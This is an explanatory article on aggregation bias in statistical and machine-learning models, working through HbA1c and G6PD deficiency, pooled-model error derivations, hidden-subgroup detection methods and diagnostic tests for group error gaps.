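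The modifiable areal unit problem is that results for geographical areas depend on how the areas are drawn. Researchers identified it in 1934 and named it in 1979, according to *Position* (Saxena, Horn and colleagues, 2024), a paper on fairness between places. Suppose a lender refuses 10% of applicants in each of a town's two western quarters and 50% in each of its two eastern quarters, with equal numbers of applicants in all four. Comparing west with east shows a gap of 40 percentage points, but comparing north with south shows no gap, because both halves have a refusal rate of 30%. The paper calls this a zonal effect and also describes a scale effect, in which the pattern changes with the size of the areas.

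*Regionalization of Multiscale Spatial Processes using a Criterion for Spatial Aggregation Error* (2015) distinguishes the ecological fallacy, in which conclusions about individual points conflict with conclusions about areas, from the areal unit problem, in which conclusions about different sets of areas conflict.

### Why a false inference is not a misfitted model

People can draw a wrong conclusion from a good model. Suppose a model predicts a 44% chance of admission for every man who applied to Berkeley and 35% for every woman. Its predictions are right on average for both sexes, but it would be a mistake to conclude from them that the departments preferred men.

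Conversely, a model can have aggregation bias even when it is fitted to unsummarised data and no trend reverses. Suppose an outcome rises by one unit for each unit of X in one group and by three units in another. A developer with complete records of every person might fit a single line with a slope of two. That line slopes upwards, as the trend in each group does, but it is too steep for the first group and too shallow for the second.

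The two ideas can also overlap. Mehrabi and colleagues describe an imaginary nutrition study in which people who eat more pasta have a higher body mass index. The participants include athletes, people with normal activity levels and people who do not exercise, and within each group those who eat more pasta have a lower index. Basing dietary advice on the overall trend would therefore be a false inference. A model that used that trend to predict people's body mass index would also fit the 2019 definition, because it would apply one rule to groups with different conditional distributions.

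This emphasis on trends is common in research on online behaviour. Lerman (2017), in *Computational Social Scientist Beware*, warned that the data in such research mix subgroups of different sizes and habits, and offered a simple test for Simpson's paradox. The survey by Mehrabi and colleagues, which Lerman co-wrote, gives a similar example from the discussion site Reddit. The average comment became shorter over time, but among people who had joined in the same year, comments became longer.

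The survey by Mehrabi and colleagues does not fully separate the two meanings. It illustrates aggregation bias with Suresh and Guttag's example of a single model for diabetes patients. But its separate entry on algorithmic bias lists the choice between fitting a regression to all the data and considering subgroups, which is close to what Suresh and Guttag call aggregation bias.

Later papers also mix the two meanings. Vakali and Tantalaki (2024), in *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases*, define aggregation bias as false conclusions about individuals, but illustrate it with a single diabetes model for all populations. Yang and colleagues define it as incorrect assumptions about individuals or subgroups, but their example, which concerns recommendations for treating type 2 diabetes, looks more like one rule applied to patients who need different ones. In a large group of patients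 better suited to one class of drug, only 14.3% were recommended it, because their overall risk of heart and kidney disease was low. In a smaller group suited to a second class, 75% were recommended the first.

Medical statisticians use the term in another sense when they combine trials that report results for subgroups. In *Consistent Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis on subgroup specific effects and interactions* (Panaro, Röver and Friede, 2025), aggregation bias arises when differences between trials distort the comparison between subgroups within them. For multiple sclerosis drugs, combining each subgroup's results separately gave a relapse rate ratio 1.26 times as high in more disabled patients as in less disabled ones, meaning that the more disabled patients benefited less. Comparing the subgroups within each trial before combining the results gave 1.35.

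The two problems called aggregation bias have different remedies. An analyst at risk of the ecological fallacy needs data on individuals. A developer with a pooled model usually has such data already, but needs better inputs or a model that can treat the groups differently.

### HbA1c: one reading, different levels of glucose

HbA1c, the example Suresh and Guttag (2019) use, is the proportion of a person's haemoglobin that has glucose attached to it. Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. Red cells normally live for about 120 days (Gordon, Hussain and colleagues, *The Sickle Effect*, 2020), so the test reflects average blood glucose over the preceding months. If red cells die sooner, their haemoglobin has less time to collect glucose, and the reading is lower than the person's glucose would normally produce.

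G6PD deficiency, an inherited enzyme disorder that usually causes no symptoms, shortens the life of red cells. Martin, Samuel and colleagues (2025), in *Undiagnosed G6PD deficiency in Black and Asian individuals is prevalent*, examined the genetic and health records of about 510,000 people in Britain. They estimated that 1 in 7 Black men and 1 in 63 Asian men carry a variant that causes the deficiency, compared with fewer than 1 in 10,000 White men. Carriers' HbA1c was on average 0.9 percentage points lower than other men's, although their glucose was almost the same. A carrier with an HbA1c of 5.6% would therefore have roughly the same glucose as another man with 6.5%, the usual threshold for diagnosing diabetes.

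Among men diagnosed with type 2 diabetes since 2011, when the World Health Organization endorsed HbA1c for diagnosis, carriers were on average 4.1 years older at diagnosis than non-carriers. Their odds of damage to small blood vessels were 1.37 times as high. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.6 to 7.7 years and 1.01 to 1.86.

*Quantifying the effect of glucose 6-phosphate dehydrogenase deficiency on glycated hemoglobin values* also found that the deficiency lowered readings, by 1.3 points in young people with type 1 diabetes but by only 0.3 points in girls with one normal and one altered copy of the gene. *HbA1c underperforms in identifying abnormal glucose tolerance* (Bentley, Ntabadde and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test also performs poorly in African immigrants to the United States who have the deficiency.

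The evidence on sickle cell trait is less consistent. People with the trait carry one copy of the sickle cell gene but don't have the disease. *Common diabetes test could miss the condition in people with sickle cell* (2026), a press release from the laboratory medicine association ADLM, warned that the standard test may fail to detect diabetes in them. *Evaluation of agreement between hemoglobin A1c, fasting glucose, and fructosamine* compared tests in 203 adults in Senegal. Among those with the trait, 27.7% were above the threshold for high blood sugar by HbA1c, but 44.6% were by fructosamine, a measure of glucose attached to proteins in the blood.

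That gap is weak evidence about the trait itself, because HbA1c also identified fewer people without the trait than fructosamine did (21% versus 33%). In both groups, HbA1c identified a little under two-thirds as many people as fructosamine. However, the two tests disagreed more widely about individuals with the trait.

However, *Impact of haemoglobin variants on the diagnostic sensitivity of glycated haemoglobin* found common laboratory methods reliable for people with sickle cell trait in sub-Saharan Africa. Differences in laboratory method may explain some of the disagreement. *Major Discordance in Hemoglobin A1c Measurement in Sickle Cell Trait*, a report on one patient, notes that the altered haemoglobin can interfere with some methods even though red cells usually have a normal lifespan.

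G6PD deficiency lowers HbA1c readings, but differences between broad ethnic groups can be in the opposite direction. *HbA1c Performance in African Descent Populations in the United States*, a review, cites one study in which African American people had higher HbA1c than White people at every level of fasting glucose, a difference that sickle cell trait did not explain. A second study found a difference of 0.19 points among people without diabetes. A developer who corrected for ethnicity by subtracting 0.19 from every Black patient's reading would increase the error for carriers of G6PD deficiency, whose readings are already too low.

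Martin and colleagues also show how these readings affect QDiabetes, a calculator that estimates a person's risk of developing type 2 diabetes within ten years. In England, 58% of general practitioners have it in their software. The team imagined two Black men aged 40, one a carrier and one not, with identical risk factors. The version without HbA1c gave both a risk of 48.6%. The team then gave each man the typical reading for men of his carrier status who later developed diabetes, which was 6.2% for the non-carrier and 5.6% for the carrier. The version with HbA1c raised the non-carrier's risk to 71% and lowered the carrier's to 30%.

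### Aggregation bias, measurement bias or both?

QDiabetes arguably shows aggregation bias because it applies one rule to HbA1c readings that mean different things in different people. At the same HbA1c, carriers have more glucose in their blood than non-carriers and so should have a higher risk of complications. P(Y′|X′) therefore differs between the two groups, and a single model that cannot tell them apart fits the 2019 definition.

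Measurement bias also describes the HbA1c example well, because HbA1c is a substitute for average glucose and a worse one in carriers. Statisticians call this differential measurement error. The relation between glucose and complications may be the same in everyone, in which case a model that used glucose itself would need only one rule. In 2021, Suresh and Guttag replaced HbA1c with the Chicago tweets as their main example of aggregation bias, without explaining why.

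The two descriptions are compatible, because unequal measurement can cause the difference between the groups' conditional distributions. Let X be a person's true glucose, X′ the HbA1c reading and Y a complication such as eye damage. If neither the reading nor the group tells us anything more about Y once we know X, then

P(Y | X′, G) = Σₓ P(Y | X = x) × P(X = x | X′, G)

The first factor in the sum is the same for everyone, but the second depends on the group because a given reading corresponds to higher glucose in carriers. The left-hand side therefore usually differs between groups too. A difference can arise even if the test works equally well in everyone. If readings contain random error, a high reading is more likely to be an error in a group where high glucose is rare.

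A developer can distinguish the explanations by measuring glucose directly in some patients from each group. If patients with the same glucose have the same risk whatever their group, the difference came from measurement, but if their risk still differs by group, the groups need different rules even with accurate inputs. The 2019 paper suggests that ethnic groups may need different rules, citing known differences in the complications of diabetes, but it does not compare people with the same glucose.

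For G6PD deficiency, it is more useful to treat the problem as measurement bias, because HbA1c affects the labels as well as the input. Doctors use HbA1c to diagnose diabetes, but it underestimates carriers' blood sugar, so carriers are diagnosed late or not at all. A separate model for carriers, trained on those diagnoses, could learn that they seldom develop diabetes. It would match the recorded labels and still miss people who are ill. A glucose test would improve both the input and the label.

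### When another variable removes the difference

Groups may seem to need different rules only because the data lack a variable. Suppose that, among loan applicants with the same income, 95% of those with savings and 75% of those without repay in both groups. At that income, 80% of applicants in group A have savings, compared with 30% in group B, so the overall repayment rate is 91% in A and 81% in B. If the developer records only income, the groups seem to need different rules. Once the developer adds savings to the inputs, a single rule serves both.

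By the 2019 definition, the first model has aggregation bias and the second does not. Whether groups have the same P(Y|X) therefore depends on what X includes. Mehrabi and colleagues list omitted variable bias separately, but it can occur together with aggregation bias. The missing variable explains why the groups' conditional distributions differ, and the pooled model fails because it does not account for the difference. Whichever label applies, a lender that used only income would underestimate most people in A and overestimate most people in B.

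This is a reason to look for missing variables before concluding that two groups are fundamentally different, although the search may not succeed. In *A1C Underperforms as a Diagnostic Test in Africans*, Briker, Aduwo and colleagues (2019) found that HbA1c performed poorly even in African immigrants to the United States without anaemia, nutritional deficiencies or haemoglobin variants, so those conditions cannot explain the whole problem. If developers cannot find the missing variable or afford to measure it, they may consider using group membership instead, which raises separate legal and ethical questions.

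### Groups that nobody has named

Neither definition requires anyone to know that the groups exist. In the British study, fewer than 1 in 50 men with G6PD deficiency had been diagnosed, so a hospital that compared its model's errors by ethnicity and sex would not have separated carriers from non-carriers. Even among Black men, about six in seven are non-carriers, so their results would dominate that group's average.

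Suresh and Guttag acknowledge that finding aggregation bias usually requires some understanding of which groups are meaningful and a reason to think they differ. Buyl and De Bie note that, in practice, companies can correct only the biases they have anticipated or discovered. One technology worker in a study they cite expected to learn of a problem when "someone raises hell online".

Checking combinations of attributes, such as sex and skin tone, helps only to a limited extent, because there are soon many combinations with few people in each. The categories can also be unreliable. Buyl and De Bie note that people may report their ethnicity differently at different times and places, and women with one altered copy of the G6PD gene fall between carriers and non-carriers.

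Including unnamed groups also makes the definition of aggregation bias too broad. After a set of loans has ended, anyone can divide the borrowers into those who repaid and those who did not. At every income, the probability of repayment is 1 in the first group and 0 in the second. If such groups counted, almost every model would have aggregation bias, and the term would mean little more than imperfect prediction.

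The definition therefore needs a restriction that Suresh and Guttag do not state. The groups must be defined by something other than the outcome, and their members must be identifiable in principle before the outcome occurs. G6PD deficiency meets this condition, because a genetic test could identify carriers long before they develop diabetes. A group that an algorithm finds by searching past errors meets it only if the group's description also picks out people in new data whose outcomes differ in the same way.

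## How a pooled model misfits its groups

The cost of fitting one rule to two groups is easiest to calculate with unlimited data, because there is then no estimation error. Suppose the outcome depends on a single feature X, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups:

group A: Y = aX + noise

group B: Y = bX + noise

A developer fits one line, Y = sX, to everyone. For a member of A, the prediction misses by (a − s)X plus the noise, so A's expected squared error is the noise variance plus (a − s)². For B it is the noise variance plus (b − s)². If A supplies a share p of the data, training chooses the slope s that minimises

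p(a − s)² + (1 − p)(b − s)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

s = pa + (1 − p)b

The pooled slope is therefore the average of the two groups' slopes, weighted by their shares of the data. If the slopes differ by D, the pooled slope lies (1 − p)D from A's and pD from B's, so

excess error for A = (1 − p)²D²

excess error for B = p²D²

All of this is approximation error.

### What balancing the data does

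The table gives the results when A's slope is 1 and B's is 2. The last column averages over everyone in the training data.

| A's share of the data | Pooled slope | Excess error, A | Excess error, B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 70% | 1.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With a 90/10 split, B's excess error is 81 times A's. Balancing the data makes the two equal at 0.25, but leaves the model wrong for both groups. This raises the average excess error from 0.09 to 0.25 if 90% of the people the model is used on come from A, and lowers it from 0.41 to 0.25 if they are evenly split between the groups.

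When one rule was right for everyone, adding 400 people from B lowered the errors for both groups. Here, adding people from B helps B only by moving the line away from A.

Equal shares produce equal total errors only if the groups are equally noisy. Suppose the noise variance is 1 in A and 3 in B. At a slope of 2, which is best for B, B's error is still 3, while A's is 2. The errors are equal only at a slope of 2.5, where both are 3.25, so closing the gap would harm both groups. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, propose a criterion that rules out this kind of harm. Among the models where no group's error can be reduced without raising another's, they choose the one with the lowest error for the worst-off group. In this example, that model has a slope of 2.

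The pooled slope also depends on how much the feature varies in each group. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) gives a formula for any number of features. With one feature, the pooled slope is an average of the groups' slopes, each weighted by the group's share times the feature's variance in that group. If X has a variance of 9 in B and 1 in A, a 90/10 split between A and B gives both slopes the same weight, and the pooled slope is 1.5. B's excess error is then 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, nine times A's, because the same error in the slope produces larger prediction errors where X varies more. Giving two groups equal weight in the training objective therefore does not always put the fitted rule midway between their own best rules.

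With limited data, the fitted slope also differs by chance from the best pooled slope, which can help one group and hurt the other. If a sample from the 90/10 population gives a slope of 1.15 instead of 1.1, A's excess error rises from 0.01 to 0.0225, while B's falls from 0.81 to 0.7225. The average rises only from 0.09 to 0.0925. Fallah and colleagues show that small estimation errors typically have little effect on the average error that training minimises but can noticeably redistribute error between groups.

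The same averaging occurs with more than two groups. *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (Arora and Wagle, 2026), a paper on estimating the effects of policies that start at different times in different places, shows that the bias for each group is the difference between its own effect and a weighted average of all the effects. For three equally large groups with slopes of 1, 2 and 3, the pooled slope of 2 is right for the middle group and wrong for the other two, so a developer who checked only the middle group would miss the error.

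### One threshold for two groups

Classification can produce a more abrupt result. Suppose test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups. Members of A have the condition if they score above 50, and members of B have it if they score above 60. The developer must choose one threshold t for everyone.

For any threshold between 50 and 60, the model misses the members of A who score between 50 and t, and wrongly flags the members of B who score between t and 60. With a 90/10 split, the total error rate in percent is

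0.9(t − 50) + 0.1(60 − t)

This is lowest at t = 50. Nobody in A is misclassified, but 10% of B are false positives. They make up 10 in 60, or about 17%, of the people in B who do not have the condition. The overall error rate is only 1%.

With a 50/50 split, every threshold from 50 to 60 has the same total error rate, 5%. A threshold of 50 puts all the errors on B, 60 puts them all on A, and 55 gives each group an error rate of 5%. If training only minimises total error, chance features of the sample may determine which one it selects. The best threshold is 50 if A's share is 51%, and 60 if it is 49%. Real scores rarely separate the classes so cleanly, so the threshold would usually move more gradually as the shares change.

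Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, compare the best single model that ignores group membership with the best separate models. When the inputs have the same distribution in both groups, their result for overall error simplifies to

error saved by separate rules = minority's share × average disagreement between the rules

In the 90/10 example, the two groups' rules give different results for 10% of people, so separate thresholds would reduce overall error by 0.1 × 10% = 1 percentage point. The reduction looks small because the minority is small. If the goal is instead to minimize the error of the worse-off group, the best single threshold is 55, and separate thresholds would reduce that error by five percentage points, whatever the groups' shares.

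### When a more flexible model helps

Replacing the straight line with a neural network would not help in the slope example. X has the same distribution in both groups, so it does not indicate which group a person belongs to. The best prediction from X alone is the average outcome of everyone with that value of X. With a 90/10 split this is 1.1X, which the straight line already gives.

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, express the general case by writing the conditional distribution as a mixture of the groups' own rules:

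P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, G = g) × P(G = g | X)

The sum runs over the groups g. If the inputs identify a person's group, P(G = g | X) is 1 for that group and 0 for the others, and a sufficiently flexible model can learn a separate rule for each group. If the inputs contain no information about group, P(G = g | X) is the group's share of the population, and every group gets the same mixture of rules.

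Martinez and colleagues derive the resulting error for a model that predicts probabilities, given unlimited data and no restriction on the model's form. Under squared loss, each group's error is the lowest error possible for that group plus the average squared distance between the group's rule and the shared prediction. This added error disappears if the groups have the same rule or if the inputs reveal the group. Wang and colleagues likewise find that separate models offer no advantage when the groups' inputs do not overlap, and help most when the inputs are similarly distributed but the rules differ. In that case, neither more data nor a different type of model can remove the added error if the inputs stay the same.

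Many real inputs give only a partial clue. Suppose the developer adds a second feature, Z, which is 1 for 80% of B and 20% of A. If the groups are equally large, 80% of the people with Z = 1 belong to B, so the best slope for them is 1.8. For people with Z = 0 it is 1.2. B's excess error falls from 0.25 to

0.8 × (2 − 1.8)² + 0.2 × (2 − 1.2)² = 0.16

With a 90/10 split, the same clue is less informative about B, because only 31% of the people with Z = 1 belong to B. The best slope for everyone with Z = 1 is then about 1.31, and B's excess error falls from 0.81 to 0.57. A small group therefore needs stronger clues than a large one before a flexible model fits its members differently.

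The model must also be able to use the clue. Adding Z, or even group membership, to an ordinary linear model would change nothing in this example. Such a model can raise or lower a group's predictions by a constant, but both groups still share one slope. The developer has to add the product of group membership and X, or choose a type of model that can learn such combinations. Even then, regularisation may drop the group indicators, as Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026) warn in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* about models that predict how people respond to a treatment. Learning more than one rule also takes more data, which is a problem for small groups.

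Medical images vary widely in how clearly they reveal which group a patient belongs to. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, trained networks to predict patients' sex, age, race or skin type from images. The AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing, ranged across 11 combinations of dataset and attribute from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays.

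The team then artificially gave the groups different rules. In one group, they relabelled a random 25% of the people with a disease as healthy. They trained networks on these labels and tested them on correct ones. Accuracy did not fall significantly for any combination with an AUC below 0.9. With so few wrong labels overall, the networks seem to have learned one mostly correct rule for everyone. Where the group was easier to identify from the images, accuracy fell more in the mislabelled group, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

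This supports the idea that a flexible network learns separate rules for groups it can tell apart. Those rules can be wrong, however, as the one it learned for the mislabelled group was.

### Misfit that looks like noise

When the inputs do not reveal the group, the misfit looks like irreducible error to anyone who sees only X and Y. Suppose the slope example has a 90/10 split and a noise variance of 1. Outcomes then scatter around the line 1.1X with an average squared error of 1.09, and no other function of X gives a lower error. An analyst without group labels would reasonably conclude that the error cannot be reduced below 1.09.

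With group labels, the analyst would see that the error is 1.01 for A and 1.81 for B, and that separate slopes would reduce both to 1. The extra 0.81 for B is approximation error relative to B's own best rule, but irreducible error relative to the best rule for everyone based on X alone.

A developer can therefore try larger models, see no improvement and wrongly conclude that nothing more can be done, when adding a new variable would help. The same could happen with a model that takes HbA1c but not G6PD deficiency status as an input.

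### Finding groups without labels

A developer cannot compare errors between groups without knowing who belongs to them. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) addresses hidden stratification, in which a model performs much worse on some unlabelled types of case within a class. For example, one well-known model was much worse at recognising a collapsed lung in X-rays that did not show a chest drain, the usual treatment, so it did worst on the images where a diagnosis mattered most.

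A pooled model can make more errors on some types of case than on others for two reasons. Some types are inherently harder because they resemble another class, and no model can avoid all the resulting errors. Others are rare, so training for the lowest average error gives them little weight.

Their method, GEORGE, has two stages:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and take its latent representation of each training example. Within each class, group similar examples into clusters. The software chooses the number of clusters, looks for small ones that standard methods miss, and discards those that seem spurious.
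2. Train a new classifier with group DRO, using the clusters as the groups.

The method relies on a classifier making the same prediction for examples with the same representation. If the classifier is much less accurate on one type of case than on another in the same class, their representations must differ somewhat, so clustering may separate them.

This reasoning does not cover every kind of aggregation bias. GEORGE can find only groups that the inputs at least partly reveal, so clustering the text could not separate the Chicago tweets from identical posts elsewhere.

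The table shows Sohoni and colleagues' published results on three image datasets. Each figure is the accuracy on the type of case that the model classifies least accurately. The last column is for group DRO, which, unlike GEORGE, needs the true types for training.

| Task | Ordinary training | GEORGE | True types known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds or landbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| Handwritten digits, below 5 or not, with few 8s | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
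| Blond or not blond | 41.1% | 52.4% | 85.9% |

Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in each task. In the blond-hair task, using representations from a large pretrained network raised the worst accuracy to 86.0%, the same as with the true types, but the same change worsened the results for the bird photographs.

The clusters matched the true types only roughly. The cluster that best matched blond men contained 90% of them, but only 13% of its members were blond men. The lowest accuracy on any cluster was also an imperfect guide to the lowest accuracy on any true type, at 59.1% versus 41.1% for ordinary training on the blond-hair task. It was still much closer to the true figure than the overall accuracy of 95.7%.

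In the photographs of skin lesions, almost half of the benign images showed a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. The overall AUC was 0.956, but it fell to 0.920 without the benign images that had a patch. In 60% of runs, GEORGE also split the remaining benign images into two clusters. Lesions that had needed a biopsy made up 77% of one cluster and less than 7% of the other, and the AUC for these lesions was 0.872. A single threshold chosen from the overall results would therefore miss more cancers than intended among the difficult cases. GEORGE's second stage barely improved these figures, so GEORGE was mainly useful here for revealing the problem.

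These experiments do not show that the hidden groups needed different rules. In the bird photographs, a single rule that ignores the background would work for every type, and group DRO still produces one model for everyone. The gains there are better evidence of a shortcut that fails on rare cases than of aggregation bias. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) addresses aggregation bias more directly by fitting a separate outcome model for each hidden group. It uses sensitive attributes to help find the groups but not as inputs to the outcome models.

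Newer methods still find only part of some hidden groups. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), a method that sorts each class into easy and hard cases placed 82.2% of landbirds on water in their class's hard group, but only 47.3% of benign skin lesion images without a patch in theirs.

### Hidden groups in chest X-rays

*Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures do not always match recorded patient details. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested this with 223,228 chest X-rays and a network used to detect enlarged hearts. They sorted the images into 15 clusters and compared the network's performance across the clusters with its performance across recorded groups, such as sex, age, race and X-ray angle.

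Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across clusters, compared with 80% to 94% across recorded groups. Sensitivity, the share of enlarged hearts that the network detected, ranged from 10% to 98% across clusters and from 39% to 60% across recorded groups. The team found the clusters in one set of images and measured performance on another, without using the correct diagnoses to assign images to clusters. A hospital could therefore assign new patients to these clusters before knowing their diagnoses.

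However, the clustering used the network's predictions as well as features of the images, which makes some of the differences in sensitivity unavoidable. In the least accurate cluster, the network predicted an enlarged heart in almost every image. It therefore detected 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly ruled one out in only 2% of the other patients. A cluster of images with high predicted scores will show roughly this pattern even if the patients have nothing else in common.

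The clusters were more strongly associated with the angle of the X-ray and the presence of medical devices than with patients' sex or race. In one cluster, which contained many men with a high body mass index, the network detected only about 10% of enlarged hearts. The team suggests that specialists should review such patients' images instead of relying on the network. Some differences between clusters remained unexplained. For example, sensitivity differed by 24 percentage points between two clusters with similar recorded characteristics.

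Images of pacemakers were common in the second least accurate cluster. Bissoto and colleagues retrained the network with group DRO, using membership in that cluster as the only group label. Balanced accuracy on patients with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, but only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so a gain of this size could be due to chance.

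## Telling the two biases apart

A high error rate for one group can result from representation bias, aggregation bias, faulty labels or outcomes that are harder to predict, so the error rate alone is not enough to identify the cause. The table compares the two biases and lists the usual effect of each change a developer might make.

| | Representation bias | Aggregation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Step in the pipeline | Choice of target population, or the sampling function s | Assumption behind the learned function f |
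| Distribution concerned | How often the group's kinds of case appear in the training data | Outcomes given the inputs, which differ between groups |
| Part of the group's error | Mainly estimation error | Approximation error, relative to the group's own best rule |
| Unlimited data, same mix of groups | Removes the excess error, unless a penalty or a small model favours the larger group | Leaves the misfit in place |
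| Rebalancing | New examples lower the group's error, often at little cost to others; reweighting old ones adds no information | Moves the rule towards the group and away from the others |
| Group label as an input | Brings little benefit, and extra parameters can raise estimation error | Lets a flexible model learn a rule for each group, given enough data |

A group with no examples is an exception to the fourth row, because more data with the same mix of groups would still contain none of its members.

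### How the two combine

Suresh and Guttag write that when both biases are present, the model may fit the dominant population. In the earlier example, the misfit arises because groups A and B need different slopes (1 and 2), and the groups' shares of the data determine which group the model fits worse.

A developer who looks only at the smaller group, B, can therefore mistake aggregation bias for a shortage of data from B. Raising B's share of the data from 10% to 50% cuts its excess error by more than two-thirds, but only because the fitted line has moved away from A.

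The invented heart-attack example leaves the same question open, because it omits whether adding women's records changed the model's performance for men. Suresh and Guttag warn that medical models often risk aggregation bias, because the same condition may present differently in men and women. If heart attacks present differently, the added records may have helped women partly by shifting the model's single rule to fit them better.

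### Checking that the gap is real

Small test groups can show large gaps by chance. Suppose a model misclassifies 40 of 400 people from group A (10%) and 6 of 40 from group B (15%). The standard error of the difference is

√(0.10 × 0.90/400 + 0.15 × 0.85/40) = 0.058

The 95% confidence interval puts B's true error rate between 6 percentage points below A's and 16 points above it. Nearly all of this uncertainty arises because B has only 40 people. Measuring B's error rate to within three points would take about 540 people from B.

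Chen and colleagues recommend a significance test based on this calculation, and more specialised tests when samples are small. Many studies also repeat the random split into training and test data and average the results. Averaging reduces the effect of luck in training, but it cannot correct for an unusual sample from B, because every repetition draws on the same few people.

Comparing many groups also raises the chance of a false positive. Five groups make ten pairs, and if the ten comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be about 40%. Chen and colleagues compared five ethnic groups using Tukey's range test, which adjusts for the number of comparisons.

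### A diagnostic procedure

If the gap is real, five tests can narrow down the cause. They require group labels and a test set that represents the use population.

1. Plot each group's error against the amount of training data, keeping the mix of groups the same. If a group's error is still falling, more data with this mix should help, though the plot does not show whose examples are responsible. If the error has levelled off, the rest is approximation error, irreducible error or both.
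2. Keep the total fixed and change the mix. If one group's error falls as its share grows and the others' errors barely change, it probably had too few examples. If the others' errors rise, the groups may need different rules, or the others may simply have lost examples they needed. Repeating the test with a larger total helps to distinguish these explanations, because losing examples matters less when there are more of them.
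3. Train one model on the group alone and another on an even mix of groups with the same total number of examples, then test both on the group. Equal totals matter because a group-specific model trained on fewer examples may do worse even if the group needs its own rule.
4. Test for group interactions, by comparing a model that uses only the inputs with one that can also use group membership and its combinations with the inputs. An improvement on test data suggests that people with the same recorded inputs have different recorded outcomes in different groups. It does not explain why. If there is no improvement, the groups may share a rule, the inputs may already reveal the group, or the group may be too small for the model to learn the difference.
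5. Estimate each group's irreducible error, for example by predicting each person's outcome from the most similar people in the same group. A high estimate suggests a need for new variables. But when there are many inputs, few people are truly similar, and Chen and colleagues note that no such estimate is certain to approach the true value without further assumptions about the data.

The curves in the first test are useful for short-range predictions but unreliable for long-range ones. Chen and colleagues fit each group's error with

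error = α/n^β + δ

where n is the number of training examples and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose a group's error is 20% with 1,000 examples and 15% with 4,000. If β is 0.5, δ is 10%. If β is 0.25, the curve passes through the same two points but δ is only 3%. The two curves still nearly agree about 16,000 examples, where they predict errors of 12.5% and 11.5%.

The third test can also mislead if a developer runs it at only one sample size. The table shows the test applied to two earlier examples. In the "one rule" example, the same rule is right for everyone, but B's members vary on ten features that are constant in A.

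| Excess error for group B | Training on B only | Training on an even mix |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, 100 examples | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| One rule, 1,000 examples | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Different slopes, 100 examples | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Different slopes, 1,000 examples | 0.001 | 0.25 |

The model trained only on B does better in every row, so its advantage alone is not evidence that the groups follow different rules. When the groups share one rule, the advantage shrinks from 0.10 to 0.01 as the data grow, but when their slopes differ, it stays at about 0.25.

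### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues applied several of these methods to real data. They define a model's "discrimination level" as the absolute difference between two groups' errors, and their theorem divides the average gap over many training samples into three parts:

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

Here N, B and V are each group's irreducible error, approximation error and estimation error, respectively. The differences can have opposite signs and cancel, so equal errors do not prove that a model serves both groups as well as it could. For instance, one group may have too few examples while the other has less predictable outcomes.

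If irreducible error differs between groups, even the best possible model will have higher error for one of them. Without new information, a developer can close that gap only by adding approximation or estimation error, usually by making predictions worse for the group with lower error. Chen and colleagues therefore argue for collecting data before constraining a model to treat groups equally.

They also point out that the irreducible error cancels when a developer compares two models, so the developer can compare their approximation errors without knowing the irreducible error. The cancellation is exact for squared error. When the loss counts wrong answers, the irreducible error in the theorem has a weight that depends on how often the model makes the best possible prediction, so it may not cancel.

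The first of their three tasks was to predict from census data whether a person earned over $50,000 a year. The data covered 32,561 people, and the model, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), did not use sex as an input. It missed 38.8% of high earners among men and 44.8% among women. Among people who were not high earners, it wrongly labelled 11.1% of men and 3.3% of women as high earners.

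The gap in the false negative rate (the share of high earners the model missed) fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data gives a gap of about 4 percentage points in the false negative rate and about 8 points in the false positive rate. The false positive gap is already roughly that size, so more data of the same kind would narrow only the false negative gap. However, the six-point false negative gap on the full data is within the margin of error, because the estimate for women is uncertain by 6.4 points.

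Irreducible error probably explains part of the difference in error rates between men and women. An estimate based on comparing similar people put this error at 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women. Only about 10% of the women earned over $50,000, compared with 30% of the men, so a model that always predicted a low income would be right for about 90% of the women. Another method gave overlapping ranges for men and women.

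The gap was larger among executives and managers than it was overall. In this group, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that more detailed job categories might help. Another possible explanation is that the same job and education relate to pay differently for women and men, which would be aggregation bias.

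The second task was to predict deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital from notes staff wrote in the first 48 hours. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they made up only 3% of the data and White patients made up 71%. Patients recorded as "Other" had the highest error rate. Hispanic and Black patients had similar death rates, 10.3% and 10.9%, but very different error rates. Neither group size nor death rate alone can explain this pattern.

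More training data reduced some of the gaps, but it did not help every group of patients whose notes suggested cancer. Error rates for these patients ranged from 12% in the Hispanic group to 30% in the "Other" group. Chen and colleagues recommended adding variables for them, such as laboratory results, instead of more notes of the same kind.

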